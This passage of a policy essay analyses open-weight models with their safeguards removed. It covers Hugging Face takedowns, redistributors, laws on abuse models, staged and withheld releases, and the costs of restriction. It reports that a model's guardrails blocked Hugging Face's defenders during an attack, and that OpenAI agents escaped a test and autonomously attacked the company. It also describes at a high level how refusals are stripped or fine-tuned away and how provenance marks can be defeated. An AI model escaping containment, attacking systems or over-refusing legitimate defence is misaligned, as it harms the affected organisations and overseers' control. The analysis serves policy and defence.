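Nobody could show that this is false. "Robust" has no attacker attached to it, the experts might have spent an afternoon typing prompts, and a reader can't tell whether the claim is about refusals or missing knowledge. A useful claim names the tier and the safeguard, says what the testers tried and how far they got, and admits what failed and what nobody tested. With invented figures, it could read:

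> Model X's developer filtered hazardous virology out of its pretraining data to stop skilled developers who have no biology training or private data. In November 2026, an outside engineer spent four weeks and $10,000 trying to restore the missing knowledge with one eight-chip server. The engineer made 120 attempts using public biology papers and public tools for editing, adapters and fine-tuning, alone and in combination. The best attempt raised Model X's score on a virology test from 27% to 33%, compared with 61% for an unfiltered version and 25% for guessing. Ordinary users can remove Model X's refusals with a ready-made tool, which took less than an hour in the test. When the engineer supplied the relevant papers, Model X answered almost as well as the unfiltered version. Nobody tested a professional team, an attacker with a virologist's help or unpublished data, languages other than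 English, or tools released after November 2026.

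## Dealing with the attackers a safeguard will not stop

Whichever tier of attackers a developer aims to stop, some attackers will remain. Hosting platforms can make it harder for ordinary users to get copies with the safeguards removed, but the developer can't keep the weights from a strong team after publishing them.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy gives it grounds to remove some stripped models, but not all. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face threatens "immediate action" against content designed to damage or break into systems, and against content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals may write malware on request even if its producer made it for writing fiction, so whether the policy covers it depends largely on what "designed" means.

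A model's description seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. The stripped GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 had "offensive cyber" in its name. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same producer still had another stripped GLM-5.3 online, which users could download after accepting some conditions. If the name was why Hugging Face removed the first model, a producer can avoid removal by choosing a blander one. But Hugging Face wasn't consistent about names either, since it left up other producers' models that openly advertised offensive hacking. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about this.

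Enforcement is also inconsistent for image models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the platform that were made to generate pornography of female celebrities, which the policy forbids.

Removing stripped models from Hugging Face could still help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering one to everybody is different. In the worked example with 100 hostile users, 72 of the 90 ordinary users found a stripped copy. If removals cut that number to 45, the total number of hostile users with an unprotected model would fall from 82 to 55. Nobody has measured how many people give up when a model is removed, and some would run a turnkey tool instead.

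### Would it be better to act on redistributors?

10a Labs argues that removing producers' models does little, because other accounts have already copied them. It sees more promise in the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies. Its own figures allow a rough comparison:

| Accounts removed | What disappears from Hugging Face | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The 22 most prolific producers | About 1,076 originals (31%) | About 2,395 originals and all 8,164 copies |
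| The three largest redistributors | 4,205 copies (52%) | 3,959 copies and all 3,471 originals |

The 52% overstates how many models would become hard to get, because several accounts may have compressed the same model. If a model has two copies, and each independently has a 52% chance of coming from one of these three accounts, the chance of losing both is only 27%. The originals would also remain available for anyone to compress again, and a newcomer could probably build something like the largest redistributor's partly automated process.

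Banning whole accounts would hurt many people who have nothing to do with stripped models, since the third-largest redistributor mostly converts ordinary models. To remove only the stripped copies, Hugging Face would first have to identify them, and nobody has shown that automatic sorting is accurate enough to do that without human review.

Acting on a registry might achieve more than acting on an account. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. 10a Labs thinks this is mainly because Ollama's registry offers the family by default and programmers can add it with one command. Removing the family from the registry would at least take away the easiest way to get it.

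### Where removed models go

The redistributor whose 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face was the second largest, so its removal comes close to testing 10a Labs' argument. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as downstream copies elsewhere. If so, the case weakens its argument, because losing a leading redistributor did not remove the supply. But 10a Labs doesn't count the surviving copies or say whether Hugging Face or the owner took the account down. Someone could find out how many of the 936 models are still available by searching for them again.

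The evidence is clearer that people move models when a platform bans them. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reports that users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short period before removal, while volunteers were already organising on the chat service Discord to save the models. A platform that wants a removal to last should probably not announce it first, and it needs other platforms to enforce similar rules.

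Some people are saving copies of open-weight models in case the originals are removed. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, describes a members-only archive that stores these copies on its members' own computers. On November 30, 2026, the archive listed 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated models, and all the source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person holds.

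The archive is tiny, and new members need an invitation or have to apply. A determined person can still get a model that survives only in an archive like this, but many ordinary users who would have found it by searching Hugging Face won't. Removing a model can therefore reduce casual use even when some copies survive.

Tse and colleagues say that after a model is released, control depends mainly on platforms and downstream services, and they suggest identity checks and monitoring of use. They also note that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone modifies it and uploads the result. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model a copy descends from and to hide an identifying mark in the weights, but people can defeat both with some effort.

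### Criminal law on models built for abuse

A platform's policy binds only its own users, but criminal law can apply to anyone in a country who makes or shares a model. Lawmakers have done the most about sexual images of children. Many countries already punish people for making or possessing such images, but a model file isn't an image, so those laws may not cover someone who only trains a model and shares it.

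Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, addresses that gap. It would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The inclusion of "adapt" matters because some abusers train LoRA adapters for existing image generators.

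By contrast, the US federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images of real people but not the models that generate them. It makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, without the person's consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

A law against models built for abuse also leaves out general models that people misuse. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests by the research group AI Forensics, in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without testers having to get around a safeguard. A prosecutor would struggle to show that somebody built an ordinary photo editor for abuse. Text models stripped of their safeguards for fiction or hacking raise the same difficulty, and neither the British nor the American offence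 is aimed at them.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Professional teams can remove a model's safeguards themselves as soon as they have the weights, so they don't need a hosting platform to tolerate altered copies. Z.AI tried to give defenders a head start. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got the model first, in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened wider access on its own servers, through a programming interface or a coding subscription, according to SemiAnalysis. It released the weights on August 28.

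During those two weeks, Z.AI could still watch for misuse and close accounts, and defenders could look for flaws before every attacker had the same tool. According to Axios, Z.AI claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. But two weeks is a short time to fix software. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and customers then have to install the update.

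The delay also didn't produce lasting refusals, since modified versions appeared within days. Z.AI had acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Staged release is most useful if bad results can stop the next stage. A two-week delay alone barely hinders a professional team of attackers, so a developer should decide beforehand which findings would make it keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues also suggest letting only approved users download the weights. That keeps out most attackers, but if one approved user leaks the file, the model is effectively an ordinary open-weight release.

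### Keeping the weights private

Withholding the weights is the most reliable way to stop a professional team from tampering with a model. Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and also restricted its use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company gave access to a consortium of dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws. Baptista and Chen describe the later Mythos 5 as Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and say it is available only to vetted organisations. Those organisations get something like what an attacker gets by stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, but Anthropic knows who they are and can end their access.

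A developer can also keep the weights private and sell access to everyone, as most American companies do. It then has to be careful about letting customers fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a private model, with ten examples and less than $0.20. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, OpenAI could change or close that service.

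Withholding a model's weights does little against a major state, which has its own developers and might steal the weights anyway. It also protects the public only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want a model opened only when there is credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks, but companies have no common standard for judging that.

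*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that by June 2026 GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at multi-step tasks for about half the running cost. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restrictions on Mythos hurt defenders instead of attackers, because attackers could run a strong open-weight model unobserved while most defenders couldn't use the best private one.

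This argument is only partly right. In Z.AI's own tests that August, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Attackers without access to Mythos therefore still lacked a useful capability. But Mythos's advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve, and defenders also waiting for access gain nothing from the delay.

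### What restriction costs

Safeguards got in Hugging Face's way when it was defending itself against an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent attacked the company in July 2026 with tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face's security team first turned to a leading American model, but the model's guardrails prevented it from helping. The team then used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack and work out its extent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the attack came from OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test.

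This is good evidence for letting defenders run capable models themselves, though Hugging Face has an interest in that conclusion because its business is hosting such models. It is weaker evidence for stripped models, because there is no sign that the team needed one. A less restricted version of the private model, offered to verified defenders, might also have worked if the team could have got access to it during an attack.

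Government restrictions can be less targeted. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline days later because a US order restricted its use by foreign nationals, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. Americans who had begun using the model for defence also lost access, although the order applied only to foreigners.

Journalists and researchers also complain that some models evade political questions. Multiverse Computing (2026), a company that sells compressed models, published "uncensored" versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6, which it says answer political questions that the originals evade. It also says accuracy didn't suffer, though this is a claim about its own product. A platform that removed every model labelled "uncensored" would delete these along with models advertised for ransomware. A fairer rule would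 require testing whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, which takes more work than checking its label.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports several views on this trade-off. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, claimed that most demand for stripped models came from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Neither view is based on a survey of users, and the available evidence on applications suggests that chat and role-play are at least as common as research. Andrew Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards. That would suit the novelist and the political journalist, but not a security tester who needs working attack code.

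Gomes argues more broadly against restriction, on the grounds that without a supervised alternative, people will move to channels that nobody monitors. Many countries would also lose their best route to advanced AI. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips that advanced models need. Elsewhere, a smaller published model that runs on local servers may be the only one a government or hospital can use without sending its data abroad.

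The evidence for this shift to unmonitored channels is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but neither involves stripped models. The move from Civitai to Hugging Face is a closer example, but Hugging Face is also a large public platform, where moderators could still have acted.

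These objections apply much more to withholding a model than to taking down copies stripped of their safeguards. A hospital that uses an ordinary open-weight model is unaffected when Hugging Face deletes a version sold for writing ransomware, but it would not have the model if the developer had never published the weights.

Gomes proposes keeping weights widely available and controlling the hardware instead, using chips that can verify what they are running and limits on large unverified jobs. Such controls might catch a team that retrains a model on hundreds of new chips, but they would do little about abliteration on a home computer.
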